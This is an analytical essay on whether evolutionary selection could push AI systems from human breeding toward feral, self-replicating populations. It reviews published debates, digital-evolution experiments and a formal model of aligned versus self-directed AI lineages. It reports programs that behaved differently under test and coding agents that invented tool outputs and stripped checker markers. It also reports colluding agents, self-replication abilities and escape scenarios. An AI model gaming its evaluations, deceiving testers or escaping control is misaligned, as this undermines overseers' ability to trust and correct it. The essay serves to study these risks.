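In April 2026 the evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published *Evolvable AI* in the journal PNAS. The abstract, as The Living Library reproduces it, defines evolvable AI as systems whose components, learning rules and deployment conditions can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution. It distinguishes a breeder scenario, in which humans set the selection criteria and control which AI systems are reproduced, from an ecosystem scenario, in which AI systems reproduce in an open environment and can persist whether or not humans chose them.

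In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry goes through the paper's examples. Developers already improve prompts and whole models through repeated rounds of variation and testing. This is breeding, because people write the tests. In the simulation Tierra, programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time without anyone scoring them. Parasites evolved there, and then parasites of the parasites. Tierra is an ecosystem, but people keep it sealed off from other computers.

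The disputed example is the Darwin Gödel Machine, which keeps an archive of coding agents. It picks an agent, has a language model write a modified version, and tests whether the new version can do anything new and useful. *Evolvable AI* describes such techniques as edging closer to an ecosystem. Boudry replies that an agent's chances of reproducing depend mostly on its scores on two sets of programming problems that humans chose. He is right that this is breeding. But people who choose a test don't choose every trait that helps to pass it, so even here the agents may acquire traits that nobody asked for.

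*Evolvable AI* also disputes the comparison with domestic animals. Farmers have bred for coat colour or the taste of milk, which don't affect their ability to control the herd. AI developers select for cognitive ability, and humans control animals largely because humans have more of it. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* claims that thousands of years of breeding made animals easier to control, while selection for intelligence will make AI better at deceiving people and escaping. Boudry replies that chess computers have far surpassed every grandmaster without becoming harder to control.

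The chess example shows that ability doesn't automatically bring ambition. But skill at finding flaws in software, unlike skill at chess, can help a system get around restrictions. Customers have good reasons to pay for software that finds such flaws, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face relied on similar skills. So Müller, Steels and Szathmáry are right that breeding can erode control even if it creates no wish to escape.

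Another objection is that the comparison with breeding assumes centralized control. Anyone can download an open-weight model, whose parameters the developer has published, and modify it. Users, hobbyists and competitors then all take part in the selection, which Müller and his co-authors think resembles ecology more than husbandry. Boudry replies that selection by many people is still breeding. Medieval crops and dog breeds came from the often unconscious decisions of thousands of people, and he thinks that such a variety of preferences makes it less likely that all AI will converge on one selfish type.

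His description of medieval breeding is almost exactly the moderate reading, in which someone chooses at every step but nobody chooses the overall result. Variety also doesn't help with traits that nearly everyone prefers. Dog owners disagree about size and coat, so breeds diverge, but few businesses want an AI that costs more or asks for permission more often. If thousands of independent buyers prefer less supervision, their independence won't prevent supervision from declining.

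*Evolvable AI* adds that selection continues after a model leaves its developer. A company may select for docility, but a platform may later select for engagement and criminals for offensive ability. Boudry accepts that this could do real harm, as tobacco companies did by designing addictive cigarettes, but he attributes the harm to human greed and sees no reason to call the AI selfish. He may be right about the blame, but the comparison is not reassuring, since cigarettes spread through the free choices of the people they harmed. Müller and his co-authors ask who was controlling whom when people bred the cannabis plant for a higher content of its active ingredient. The question is fanciful if taken literally, but breeders can want traits that are against their own interests.

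### Breeders who see only the outside

In July 2026 PNAS published a commentary by Boudry and an answer to it. *Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) argues that even breeding under human control can go wrong, because people will inevitably judge complex AI by its outward behaviour, which limits their ability to test for rare catastrophic failures. Boudry replies in *What Does AI Want?* that dog breeders were in the same position. For millennia they selected dogs by appearance and behaviour while knowing nothing about the underlying genetics.

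Dog breeding shows that people can tame a population from the outside, but it doesn't show that they can eliminate rare failures. Suppose a model does something disastrous once in every 100,000 uses. A test of 1,000 uses would miss the fault 99% of the time, yet a million uses a day would produce about ten disasters daily. Every copy of the model would have the same fault, whereas one dog's tendency to bite without warning isn't shared by every other dog.

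Still, selection doesn't favour a fault merely because testers overlook it. If the fault doesn't affect how many copies people make, selection only fails to remove it. Müller and colleagues therefore show that breeding can produce harmful results that breeders don't expect. To show that it pushes towards a loss of control, they would need a harmful trait that also increases adoption. Hendrycks suggests one such trait in AI, which is appearing useful without being so. People can reward only what they believe to be true, so a model may do better by telling them what they want to hear.

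The two sides disagree more sharply about deception. Müller and colleagues say that deception, whether it evolved or emerged in training, gives AI leverage over people that could help AI gain the ability to replicate with heritable variation. Boudry denies that language models deceive in the biological sense. A moth's genes benefit when its wings fool predators, because the deception helps them spread. He argues that a deployed language model has no comparable stake and produces deceptive text because it learned from people who deceive.

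This goes too far, because Boudry himself describes strong pressure from companies, regulators and consumers that has made AI cooperative to the point of sycophancy. Flattery can therefore affect which models leave successors, just as a companion chatbot's manner can. He is more convincing when he says that laboratories retrain models they catch deceiving, so that deception tends to reduce fitness, although retraining works only against deception that somebody notices.

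The sceptics have the stronger case on scheming, in which an AI hides selfish aims so that its developers will keep it. Boudry and Friederich point out that an AI that hides its selfishness to survive selection must already be selfish, so selection can't have made it selfish. A properly Darwinian explanation would require deceit to build up gradually over many generations without ever provoking an effective response from the designers, and they know of no compelling reason to expect that. A model might come to scheme in some other way, and the result could be catastrophic, but blind selection would not be the cause.

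### How close AI is to going feral

A domestic population goes feral when it escapes human control and reproduces by itself. Nobody in this debate thinks it would be harmless for AI to do the same. Boudry and Friederich expect that if AI systems copied themselves without supervision and competed for money and computing time, many generations of competition would produce AI with animal-like agency that might resist being switched off. *Evolvable AI* warns that an imperfect effort to control replicating AI would favour whatever evaded it, just as antibiotics that kill most bacteria leave the resistant ones to multiply.

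Boudry accepts this, and thinks somebody will probably release feral AI, by accident or from malice. He expects the result to resemble the long contest between computer viruses and antivirus software, which neither side has won and which has never been truly catastrophic. Researchers at the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research are more pessimistic, because humans and AI draw on common resources and an efficient replicator would eventually divert some that people need to survive. Such a replicator wouldn't need great intelligence, just as the rabies virus needs none to manipulate mammals.

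Computer viruses are the best precedent available, but they can't redesign themselves with much insight. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* explains why evolvable AI might be able to. Bacteria can acquire resistance by taking up genes that other lineages have already evolved, and a language model could similarly predict which function it needed, find code for it and add the code to itself. However, a reader's comment beneath Boudry's essay observes that feral dogs aren't wolves. They still wag their tails because they descend from animals that people shaped. Feral AI might likewise keep much of its trained docility at first, though presumably not for long if docile copies left fewer successors.

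AI systems have quickly become better at the skills that escape would require. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found that success on tests of component skills for self-replication rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years. It cautioned that success in controlled tests doesn't mean a model could replicate itself under real-world conditions. Müller and colleagues cite more recent work from 2025 and 2026 in which AI systems replicated themselves without being explicitly asked to and made unauthorized copies by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. They acknowledge that these abilities didn't come from evolution, but say the abilities make a transition to the ecosystem scenario possible.

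A feral population must copy itself, keep finding computers to run on, and go on meeting Lewontin's conditions for many generations while people try to delete it. Nothing in the July exchange documents such a population outside a sealed environment, and Müller and colleagues themselves say that evolvable AI may be only at its first steps. The Hugging Face intrusion showed that agents can leave the environment in which people put them, but not that they can sustain a reproducing population outside it. It therefore doesn't prove that the line between domesticated and feral has collapsed, as a reader's comment beneath Boudry's rejoinder claims.

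*Evolvable AI* asked whether AI was approaching a "Wuhan moment". Boudry objected that the coronavirus came from a lineage with an immense history of selection in wild animals, while people have bred AI for as long as it has existed. Müller and colleagues answered that they meant people had known the routes by which new diseases reach humans and could have regulated them more strictly. That is a reasonable point about prevention, but it doesn't make AI's evolutionary history any more like the virus's.

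Breeding may also gradually turn into an ecosystem without any AI escaping. A company could let an AI agent start copies of itself when work piles up, adjust their instructions, and shut down the ones that perform badly. The company would own every copy and could stop them all, but no person would decide which ones reproduced. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, find the distinction between breeders and ecosystems useful but warn that it will be hard to use in governance until someone turns it into measurable thresholds. Without them, people could disagree indefinitely about which category this company falls into.

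### Whether the breeder is still human

The domestication argument assumes that a person does the breeding. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. People supervise this work. The figure is Anthropic's estimate of its own operations, based on ratings produced by its own models.

Even an accurate figure for the share of research that Claude leads wouldn't settle who the breeder is. A plant breeder can leave the crossing and measuring to assistants and still decide which seeds to sow. Similarly, Anthropic's staff remain the breeders at 26%, and arguably at 90%, if they set the goals of training, decide what counts as a pass and choose which models to release. But Claude could lead the same share of research while staff approve whatever it recommends because nobody has time to check, in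 which case they would be breeders in name only.

Hendrycks predicts that people will lose influence over the next generation of AI once AI runs its development, and that the systems least constrained by their original programmers will improve fastest and drift furthest from their intended nature. Boudry and Friederich reply that this wouldn't be blind selection either, because an intelligent AI would plan its successors according to explicit criteria. They see no reason for a superintelligent AI to submit to a process as bumbling as natural selection. This defends their thesis about evolution well, but the scenario is no safer for humans, who would have lost control to an AI's plans. Under the definitions used so far, the scenario supports the mixed reading, not the claim about selection alone.

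The reply also works best for a single AI that directs its own development. Suppose twenty companies each let an AI design its successor, and the successors compete for customers. Every lineage would have an intelligent designer, but none of them would control which lineages survived. Each designer might have to drop a safeguard it wanted to keep because a rival had already dropped it, as human firms sometimes do.

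## Looking at what selection has favoured in experiments

Whether competition would push rival AI designers to drop their safeguards depends on what selection favours. The debate so far has relied heavily on analogies with lions, dogs and airlines. Researchers have also run selection experiments on self-copying programs, farm animals and AI systems, and several of them got traits they hadn't intended. For the strict and moderate readings, it matters whether each trait gave its carriers influence over anything around them, and whether it could have spread if the carriers had wanted nothing.

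### Parasites from a single flipped bit

The ecologist Thomas Ray built Tierra, a sealed ecosystem in which nobody scores the programs. In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (1991), Ray started each run with one program of 80 instructions, which could only copy itself. The programs shared a block of memory with room for 60,000 instructions, and each got a slice of processor time in turn. Once the memory was 80% full, the system began deleting programs, mostly old ones and ones that had made many errors. Copying errors flipped about one bit for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied.

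Parasites typically appeared within the first few million executed instructions, which Ray's laptop could run in well under an hour. A Tierran program finds its own parts by searching for short marker patterns, and a single flipped bit can turn the marker for the copying routine into the marker for the end of the program. The mutant then calculates its length as 45 instructions instead of 80, and its offspring lack the copying routine. They can't reproduce alone, but Tierra lets programs run, but not overwrite, one another's code, so a 45-instruction program can use a neighbour's copying routine. It also has less to copy, so it competes better than its host.

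This parasite harmed its hosts only by competing with them, and it couldn't replace them because it needed them to reproduce. When Ray put it together with the original program, the two coexisted indefinitely. In freely evolving runs, 79-instruction programs that resisted the parasite appeared, followed by a 51-instruction parasite that partly overcame their resistance. Hyper-parasites then evolved. When a parasite ran a hyper-parasite's copying routine, the routine kept control and reset the parasite's processor, so that it copied the hyper-parasite from then on. Hyper-parasites drove the parasites to extinction and dominated the population. Some of their descendants could copy themselves only with the help of similar neighbours, and cheats then invaded those groups.

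So selection alone moved control of processors from one set of programs to another, even though programs of a few dozen instructions have no desire for processors. But Ray made this possible by letting programs run their neighbours' code, and he notes that the operating system helps determine which relationships between programs are possible. The equivalent for AI is the set of permissions that companies grant.

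Müller and colleagues conclude from decades of such work that selfish replication reliably produces cheating, parasitism, deception and manipulation, even in very simple systems. Tierra supports this for parasitism and cheating. It is harder to establish that this happens reliably, because people tend to remember and report the surprising cases. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) presents 32 anecdotes chosen from 90 submissions by researchers. Such a collection is good evidence of what selection can do, but weak evidence of how often it simply does what the experimenter wanted.

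### Programs that behaved differently under test

One of these anecdotes comes from Avida, another world of self-copying programs. Avida's programs run faster, and so copy themselves faster, if they perform certain computing tasks. Charles Ofria wanted to study how programs evolve to tolerate harmful mutations, and tried to hold copying speed constant so it wouldn't confuse the results. Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused, ran the mutant in a separate test environment, and deleted it if it copied itself faster than its parent. Copying rates stayed level for a while and then began to rise.

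Ofria found that the test environment always supplied the same inputs. Programs had evolved to stop copying when they received those inputs, so they survived the test and went on to copy quickly in the main environment. He then drew the test inputs at random from the same distribution as the ordinary inputs. This helped, but programs then evolved to perform the rewarding tasks only some of the time. A program that did a task half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test and could still gain speed afterwards. He finally solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each line of descent and deleting any program that would otherwise have outpaced its ancestors.

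Ofria's rule in Avida deleted mutants that were fast under test and spared those that were fast only outside it, so the latter accumulated. Boudry and Friederich doubted that selection could produce deceit step by step without provoking an effective response. In Avida, it twice produced something that worked like deceit before the response became effective. But the programs had no representation of the test or the person running it, no wish to pass and no hidden aim, so they don't show selection producing a schemer. The evidence is also one researcher's account, with no count of how many populations did this.

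Lehman and colleagues describe something similar in small robots. Researchers evolved the robots to find food and avoid poison, which were both red lights that looked the same until a robot came close. Each robot could also switch on a blue light. When robots had evolved to treat blue as a sign of food, some competitors evolved to show blue beside poison. In other experiments, robots turned on their blue lights after finding food but drove behind it, where others couldn't see the signal. The researchers had expected competing robots to simply leave their lights off.

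### Hens chosen by the cage and foxes chosen by temperament

Animal breeders have much more control than Ray had, because they decide which animals mate. They can still get a trait they don't want if they select individuals for results achieved at the expense of others. A hen that pecks her cage-mates may lay more eggs than they do, so a farmer who breeds from the best individual layers may get more aggressive hens.

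In an experiment that began in 1982, the American geneticist William Muir instead housed each family of White Leghorn hens in a shared cage and selected or rejected the family as a group. Muir reported in *Poultry Science* in 1996 that annual deaths fell from 68% in the second generation to 8.8% in the third, about the same rate as among unselected hens kept one to a cage. Annual egg production rose from 91 to 237 eggs per hen.

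The evidence about individual selection is less clear. Muir and James Craig compared the group-selected hens with a commercial strain bred mainly for the output of individual birds, and far more of the commercial hens died in crowded cages. The strains had different histories, so the method of selection may not explain the whole difference. Muir's cages also held relatives, which makes it easier for gentleness to spread, because the cage-mates that benefit from a hen's gentleness share many of her genes. And because hens have motives, the experiment can't show whether aggression would spread among things that lack them.

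It does show that control of reproduction isn't enough. Two companies with full control over which AI sales agents they renew would favour different agents if one renewed whichever agent closed the most deals and the other judged whole teams. The first could favour agents that take customers from their colleagues.

The Russian fox experiment is the best evidence for the domestication argument. In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began breeding farmed silver foxes solely for their reaction to people, and Lyudmila Trut continued the work for decades. They typically let no more than about 5% of males and 20% of females breed. By the sixth generation, some pups whimpered for attention and licked the experimenters. From 1970 the same institute bred a second line for aggression towards people, and those foxes became aggressive. The two lines together are stronger evidence than the tame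 line alone, because they show that the foxes' behaviour changed in whichever direction the breeders selected.

Fur farmers had been breeding the founding foxes' ancestors since the nineteenth century, so the foxes weren't wild and the change may have been easier than it looks. More important for AI, Belyaev and Trut could measure the trait they wanted by putting a hand near the fox. An AI developer who wants a system to defer to people in an unfamiliar crisis has to judge it by how it behaves in easier situations, as Ofria did when he relied on a separate test environment.

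Helpful traits can also survive selection by accident. Lehman and colleagues report that researchers used a simulator called Aevol to evolve digital organisms that secreted a molecule that helped all their neighbours. The researchers then increased the penalty for secreting it. Most populations soon lost the genes for secretion, but some kept them every time the experiment was repeated from the same starting point. In those populations, the secretion genes overlapped with genes for essential functions, so a mutation could hardly remove one without damaging the other. By the same logic, a safeguard that shares its workings with something customers pay for might survive market pressure that would eliminate a separate one.

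### Recommenders that changed their audience

Engineers sometimes use population-based training, in which they train many AI learners in parallel and, at regular intervals, replace the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. They also make small random changes to settings such as how quickly each learner adjusts. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) asked whether adding this layer of selection would change what learners do even if the scoring stayed the same.

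One of their tests is a game that each learner plays against its own previous move. Defecting always earns half a point more than cooperating in the current round, but having cooperated in the previous round adds a full point. A learner that always cooperates therefore averages 0 per round, and one that always defects averages −½. The researchers set the basic training algorithm to count only the current round, so it should teach every learner to defect. Without the extra layer of selection, it almost always did. With population-based training and large populations, learners often cooperated, giving up reward now to improve their own situation later.

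Copying explains most of this, because a learner that happened to have cooperated was in a better position when scores were compared and so was more likely to be copied. The researchers checked this by moving learners between parallel games, so that the benefit of cooperating went to whichever learner arrived next. Cooperation fell almost to its normal level, though it still reached 20% in one setting with only ten learners.

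This is an unusually clear demonstration that selection on results can favour systems that invest in the future even when their own training ignores it. But the behaviour alone doesn't prove that selection caused it. A different algorithm, with no copying between learners, also settled into cooperating 80 to 90% of the time in three of five runs, because it didn't separate the effects of its current move from those of its previous one.

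Krueger and colleagues then simulated a news site with 20 learners, and repeated the simulation 20 times. Each learner had to predict which article a user would click on. Users grew more interested in whatever topic they saw at the top of the page, and how often they used the site depended on how much they liked it. A learner could therefore become more accurate by learning more about the audience's interests or by making the audience more predictable.

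Under population-based training, accuracy rose faster, and users' interests and the mix of users also changed faster. Within a few hundred steps, the audience typically consisted of a single type of user. Above 60% accuracy, learners that had gone through selection also changed the audience more than ordinary learners of the same accuracy, while below 60% they changed it less. Moving learners between copies of the site did little to reduce these changes in this experiment.

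The experiment shows that selection can add to influence that a system already has over its audience. It can't show that selection creates such influence from nothing, because the researchers built these shifts into the simulation and ordinary learners caused them too. Each learner was a one-layer network with no model of what users think or feel, so the effect didn't depend on a learner wanting to change the audience.

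### Language-model agents under selection

Boudry and Müller's group disagree about the Darwin Gödel Machine, which produced mostly what its designers wanted. Zhang, Hu and colleagues ran it for 80 rounds in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025). The code around each agent's language model evolved, including the agent's tools and working methods, but the model itself stayed the same. Success on SWE-bench, a set of real software-repair tasks, rose from 20% to 50%, and success on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Typical improvements were a tool that could edit part of a file instead of rewriting all of it, and making several attempts and choosing the best. The researchers found no harmful behaviour. The agents could not change the procedure for choosing which agents became parents.

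Agents sometimes claimed to have run a test, and even made up its output, when they had run nothing. In a side experiment, Zhang and colleagues ran 150 rounds of selection against this behaviour, scoring each agent on three tasks. Their checking code added special markers to the record of every genuine use of a tool, and treated the same markers in the agent's own text as a sign of invention. One agent scored 1.67 out of 2 with a partial but real solution. Another scored a perfect 2 by removing the markers, so the checking code could no longer detect invented tool use. The researchers had hidden the checking code from the agents, and they report that such cheating was more common when agents could see it.

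The source of variation here was very different from that in Avida, where mutations were random. Each parent agent analysed its own test results, proposed a change and then wrote it, so a language model may have understood why removing the markers would raise the score. Selection kept the cheat but may have had little to do with inventing it. In the terms of the Price equation, some of the change happened within lineages.

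Two related systems, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, also let the procedure for modifying agents be modified, according to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026). *Huxley-Gödel Machine* changes the unit of selection, much as Muir did. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) reports that it guides evolution with a measure of how productive whole clades are. A clade is an ancestor together with all its descendants, and people still define what counts as productive.

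In 2026 *DarwinX* applied selection to a population of "harnesses", the prompts, tools and control code that surround a language model. A new variant could join the population only if it solved additional tasks without failing those already solved. The score used during selection rose from 0.505 to a perfect 1.000, but the pass rate on 41 tasks not used during selection rose only from 61.0% to 68.3%, or three more tasks solved. The variant that did best during selection wasn't the best on these new tasks. Much of the perfect score therefore reflected a close fit to familiar tasks.

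*DarwinX* also provides some evidence that selection did not favour cheating. The researchers audited every attempt at 1,260 web-browsing tasks and threw out invalid successes. This lowered the original harness's score by 9.5 percentage points and the evolved one's by only 1.4. So selection on a score doesn't always make a system less honest in how it achieves that score. But task-completion scores don't measure whether an evolved harness also asks people for fewer decisions, which is the trait that matters most under the moderate reading.

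*Alignment Tipping Process* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) studies how agents change after training, as they learn from their own results and each other's. Agents first worked on easy mathematics problems, where a calculating tool was not worth using, and then on hard problems, where it helped. One small model, trained to use the tool, initially used it on 57.3% of hard problems. After five easy problems, it used the tool on 17.2% of hard problems, and its accuracy on them had dropped from 59.2% to 45.2%. Some of the drop may come from the longer prompt rather than from the payoffs recorded in it.

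In another experiment, eight agents repeatedly decided whether to collude. Colluders gained 20% on their capital if enough agents joined and lost 20% if too few did, while agents that stayed out kept what they had. When four colluders were enough, the untrained model initially colluded 76.8% of the time, and the most effective training against collusion reduced this to 35.7%. Over three rounds, collusion rose when two or four colluders were needed and fell, often to nearly zero, when six or eight were needed. In one group, five agents colluded in the first round, then seven, then all eight.

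Han and colleagues never copied or replaced an agent. Only behaviour spread, as agents saw what had worked, somewhat as Alchian's firms imitate successful rivals. But these agents reasoned explicitly about rewards and what the others would probably do, so the result is closer to the mixed reading than to blind selection. Training also did not always wear off. In a bargaining experiment, agents trained to stick to an assigned side rarely deviated over six rounds, while untrained agents did so more and more.

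### Influence over surroundings and influence over a score

Tierra and the news simulation provide the best evidence that selection can favour influence over the surroundings. In Tierra, hyper-parasites took over other programs' processors. In the news simulation, selected recommenders changed their audiences more than equally accurate rivals did. Neither result required a desire, a plan or an experimenter who wanted it. Muir's work suggests that aggressive hens gain in much the same way by making their neighbours worse off, although the hens presumably had desires. The colluding agents also changed others' incentives, but they did so through reasoning and imitation.

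Avida's programs and the agent that removed the markers influenced only their own evaluations. *DarwinX* may not have involved even that, since a system can overfit to familiar tasks without interfering with a test. The foxes developed the trait their breeders measured.

A program that games its score can also gain influence. Lehman and colleagues describe an experiment in which candidate programs earned marks for matching correct answers stored in shared files. One program deleted the files, and the scoring code then gave it and all its rivals perfect marks, so the deletion gave it no advantage over them. Selection would favour that kind of interference more strongly if only the program responsible benefited. An AI system that could alter the records managers use to compare it with its competitors would meet that condition, and would also gain some control over the managers' decisions.

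None of these experiments produced anything close to influence over a society. Tierra's programs could gain processor time in one block of memory, and the simulated readers were just numbers, with no way to complain, organize or change the rules built into the simulation. No variant could acquire money or legal authority, and nobody's livelihood depended on keeping one. None of the experiments produced irreversible control either. Ofria changed his test until it worked, and Ray could end a run at any time.

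The effects in these experiments have been small partly by design, so their size can't count as evidence that larger effects won't happen. Ray ran his programs on a simulated computer because he feared that self-copying code that evolved on real machines might be difficult to eradicate. A test at the scale of a society would need systems that people had come to depend on, and it would have to continue while those people tried to take back decisions from the systems. It would also need good records, such as those kept by Ray's software, which saved the immediate ancestor of each successful new genotype and so let him reconstruct the whole family tree.

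## Estimating how strong and how fast the selection is

Tierra could produce parasites in under an hour because its programs reproduced as fast as a processor could copy them. Companies replace their AI systems far less often. Even if selection sometimes favours influence, it may therefore be too slow to matter, because people would have decades to notice the trend and respond. Whether it is too slow depends on how rare a trait is when it first appears, how large its growth advantage is, and how long a generation lasts.

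### How long a rare variant takes

Suppose a variant starts with a fraction *z* of its rival's numbers and leaves *m* successors for each one the rival leaves. The ratio between them then grows by a factor of *m* in each generation, and they draw level when it reaches 1, so

generations needed = log(1/*z*) ÷ log(*m*)

Under this rule, a variant that starts with 1 copy for every 1,000 of its rival and has a 5% growth advantage needs 6.91 ÷ 0.0488, or about 142, generations to equal its rival in number. That is about 35 years if a generation lasts three months, but under 3 years if it lasts a week. With a 50% advantage, the variant needs only about 17 generations, which is a little over four years at three months each and about four months at one week each. These inputs are illustrative, not measurements of any AI system.

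Starting out rare delays a variant less than one might expect. A variant that starts at one in a million takes only twice as long to reach half of the population as one that starts at one in a thousand. Halving a small growth advantage also roughly doubles the time. After reaching half, a variant with a 5% advantage needs another 94 generations to reach 99%.

The rule assumes a steady advantage and ignores luck. A prompt that only three offices use may disappear because those offices close, however good it is. Conditions may also fluctuate, so a variant gains in some generations and loses in others. Lo and Zhao show that in their model, the rule then gives a lower bound on the average wait if log(*m*) is replaced by the average difference in log growth.

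### Cowen's request for a model

The rule takes the growth advantage as given, but much of the dispute is about which traits would have one. The economist Tyler Cowen complained about this gap in April 2023 in *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, a Marginal Revolution blog post about Hendrycks's paper. He wrote that evolutionary biology and economics are full of formal models, yet Hendrycks offered verbal arguments and put the probability of doom above 80%.

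Cowen wanted any model to include two assumptions. The first is that people will reproduce and recommend the AIs that please them, at least in the early days, and most people don't look for ruthlessness in an assistant. The second is that people can use contracts that tie what an AI receives to what it delivers, as employers do with staff. If AIs shirked completely, people might stop investing in them, which would reduce the AIs' fitness.

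In a preprint dated November 2026, Lo and Zhao model a population of "instances", each a fixed amount of computing power, enough to run one copy of a reference model. In every generation, an instance either spends a fraction *c* of its resources on a service to people or puts everything into its own replication. The model calls the first behaviour "aligned" and the second "self-directed", and these labels describe only behaviour. A lineage passes on *f*, the share of its instances that behave in the aligned way.

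Helping people uses resources, so a lineage that helps would normally lose ground to one that doesn't. Shared failures can prevent this, because people may be more likely to restore the lineage that helps. Each generation has a probability *p* of a shock that affects all instances of a lineage, such as a fault in their shared parameters or a loss of power to their computers. After a shock, people restore some instances, and the lineage may restore some itself. An aligned instance gets human help with probability *s*, the targeting accuracy, and a self-directed instance gets it with probability 1 − *s*. Perfect targeting means *s* = 1, while at *s* = ½ people help both kinds equally often.

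Growth compounds, so a lineage that does brilliantly for 49 generations and dies in the 50th has lost. Selection in the model therefore favours the lineage with the highest average logarithm of growth. The simplest case has perfect targeting, no self-restoration, and no human help except repairs after a shock. A lineage's numbers after a shock are then proportional to *f*, and its growth in a normal generation is proportional to 1 − *cf*. Selection favours the value of *f* that maximizes

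*p* × log(*f*) + (1 − *p*) × log(1 − *cf*)

and the peak is at *f* = *p*/*c*. Aligned behaviour works like an insurance policy here. Lineages buy more of it when disasters are frequent and less when the premium is high.

Imperfect targeting and self-restoration both reduce the value of the insurance. If *R* is the lineage's own restoration capacity divided by the human one, the selected aligned share is

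*f*\* = *p*/*c* − (1 − *p*) × (1 − *s* + *R*) ÷ (2*s* − 1)

for any *s* above ½, with negative results counted as 0 and results above 1 counted as 1.

Suppose the probability of a shock is 0.02 and aligned behaviour uses 0.05 of an instance's resources. With perfect targeting and no self-restoration, the selected share is 0.40. It falls to about 0.20 if the lineage's own restoration capacity is a fifth of the human one, and to zero at about 41%. AI lineages could therefore still rely on people for most of their repairs and have nothing to gain by helping them. Mistakes by people also lower the share. With no self-restoration, it is 0.28 at 90% accuracy and zero below about 78%.

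At *s* = ½, selection favours giving no help. This holds even if aligned instances make humanity richer and better at maintaining AI, because competing lineages benefit from those improvements without contributing to them. Lo and Zhao's first theorem therefore counts against the hope, which goes back to Butler, that machines will treat people well because they depend on them.

### What customers' rewards change

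The figures above leave out Cowen's first assumption, because people in that version reward AI only after a disaster, whereas real customers pay every month. Lo and Zhao also allow rewards in normal generations, which changes the result considerably. Selection then favours full alignment whenever (2*s* − 1) × *B* is at least *c*, where *B* is the reward as a fraction of what an instance normally produces. With a cost (*c*) of 0.05 and an accuracy (*s*) of 90%, a reward of about 6% is enough, even if shocks are very rare.

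So the model supports Cowen more than its gloomier results suggest. However, its accuracy parameter, *s*, measures whether people reward AI that benefits them, while Cowen assumes they reward AI that pleases them. A flattering adviser may please its customers and give them bad advice. When customers can't tell flattery from good advice, *s* moves towards ½ and the required reward grows. At 55% accuracy, the required reward is half of what an instance normally produces.

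Cowen's contracts are harder to map onto the model, because its AIs don't reason about incentives. The nearest equivalent is penalising the replication of systems that people judge to be self-directed. If people judge imperfectly and the penalty is too harsh, selection can favour AIs that only look compliant.

The model also assumes that instances of a lineage behave independently, so that some can help people while others replicate. This is doubtful, because copies of one model often behave alike. Lo and Zhao examine the opposite extreme, in which all instances of a lineage do the same thing in each generation. A lineage then can't combine the two behaviours, and selection favours either full alignment or none. With the same shock probability and cost, perfect targeting and no normal-time rewards, selection favours full alignment only if the lineage's own restoration capacity is below about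 9% of the human capacity. If AI copies are as uniform as they seem, a modest gain in self-reliance could abruptly remove the advantage of helping people.

### How much help people would need

Selection could favour some help and still not enough. To find out how much people need, Lo and Zhao assume that human population growth equals

growth without AI + exposure × (*f* × benefit − (1 − *f*) × harm)

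where benefit comes from aligned behaviour, harm comes from self-directed behaviour, and exposure rises as AI becomes more abundant relative to people. If exposure can increase without limit, the last term eventually outweighs everything else. Human growth then stays positive only if *f* is above harm ÷ (benefit + harm), which is the coexistence threshold. If exposure has a ceiling, the growth people would have had anyway makes up for some of the harm, and the threshold is lower.

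For example, if self-directed behaviour does half as much harm as aligned behaviour does good, the threshold for the aligned share is one third. Under perfect targeting and with the earlier shock probability and cost, the share drops below one third once the lineage's own restoration capacity reaches about 7% of the human capacity. Aligned behaviour disappears only at 41%. Between 7% and 41%, AI would still provide services that people valued, but the human population would eventually shrink. Lo and Zhao prove this for AI populations that could outgrow humans even without human repairs. In their model, AI that can't restore itself at all cannot drive the human population to zero, because it collapses as the humans who repair it dwindle.

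The two populations can also make each other grow or shrink. More people can repair more AI, which makes their goodwill more valuable and raises the aligned share. Lo and Zhao simulated this feedback 1,000 times with identical starting conditions and different random shocks. Human repair capacity began low, so the selected share started below the threshold of 0.32, but AI was still scarce enough for the human population to grow. In 52% of the runs, the selected share rose above the threshold within ten human generations, and human growth was secure from then on.

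In the two runs that Lo and Zhao describe in detail, early shocks helped humans. AI suffered five shocks during the first human generation in the run that humans won, and only one in the run that they lost. The shocks limited AI's numbers, which gave the human population, and with it the capacity for repair, time to grow.

The 52% shows that luck can decide the outcome when the two sides are closely matched, as they were under the inputs the researchers chose. It is not an estimate of humanity's chances, and other inputs give very different results. Lo and Zhao drew 400,000 combinations from ranges they describe as illustrative, with human repairs as the only support and no self-restoration, and the selected share exceeded the threshold in 2.4% of them. That figure rose to 99.7% with more favourable ranges for shocks, targeting accuracy, cost and the threshold, and to 36.4% when a normal-time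 reward of 0.20 was added to the original ranges.

The threshold concerns human numbers, but a similar one could exist for human control. If some AI systems return decisions to people while others take them away, it matters how common the first kind is, not just whether a few survive selection.

### A 13-fold loss and a 2,000-generation wait

Lo and Zhao's estimates of speed seem to contradict each other. In one calculation, aligned behaviour carries a 5% penalty and people support AI systems indiscriminately, so helping people brings a system no extra support. Fully aligned systems then shrink by 5% per normal generation relative to fully self-directed ones. If there are 50 AI generations in one human generation and shocks are rare, aligned systems fall to 0.95^50, or about 0.077, of their initial relative size over that period, a 13-fold loss.

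In three other cases, Lo and Zhao started with a population that human control had made mostly aligned. They then removed the control and measured how long the average aligned share took to come within 0.05 of its long-run value. The median time was between 600 and 2,200 AI generations. At 50 AI generations per human generation, the slowest case would take about 45 human generations, or more than a thousand years. During the first human generation, the average aligned share stayed at or above 0.87 in all three cases, although the long-run values were 0.48, 0.20 and 0.38.

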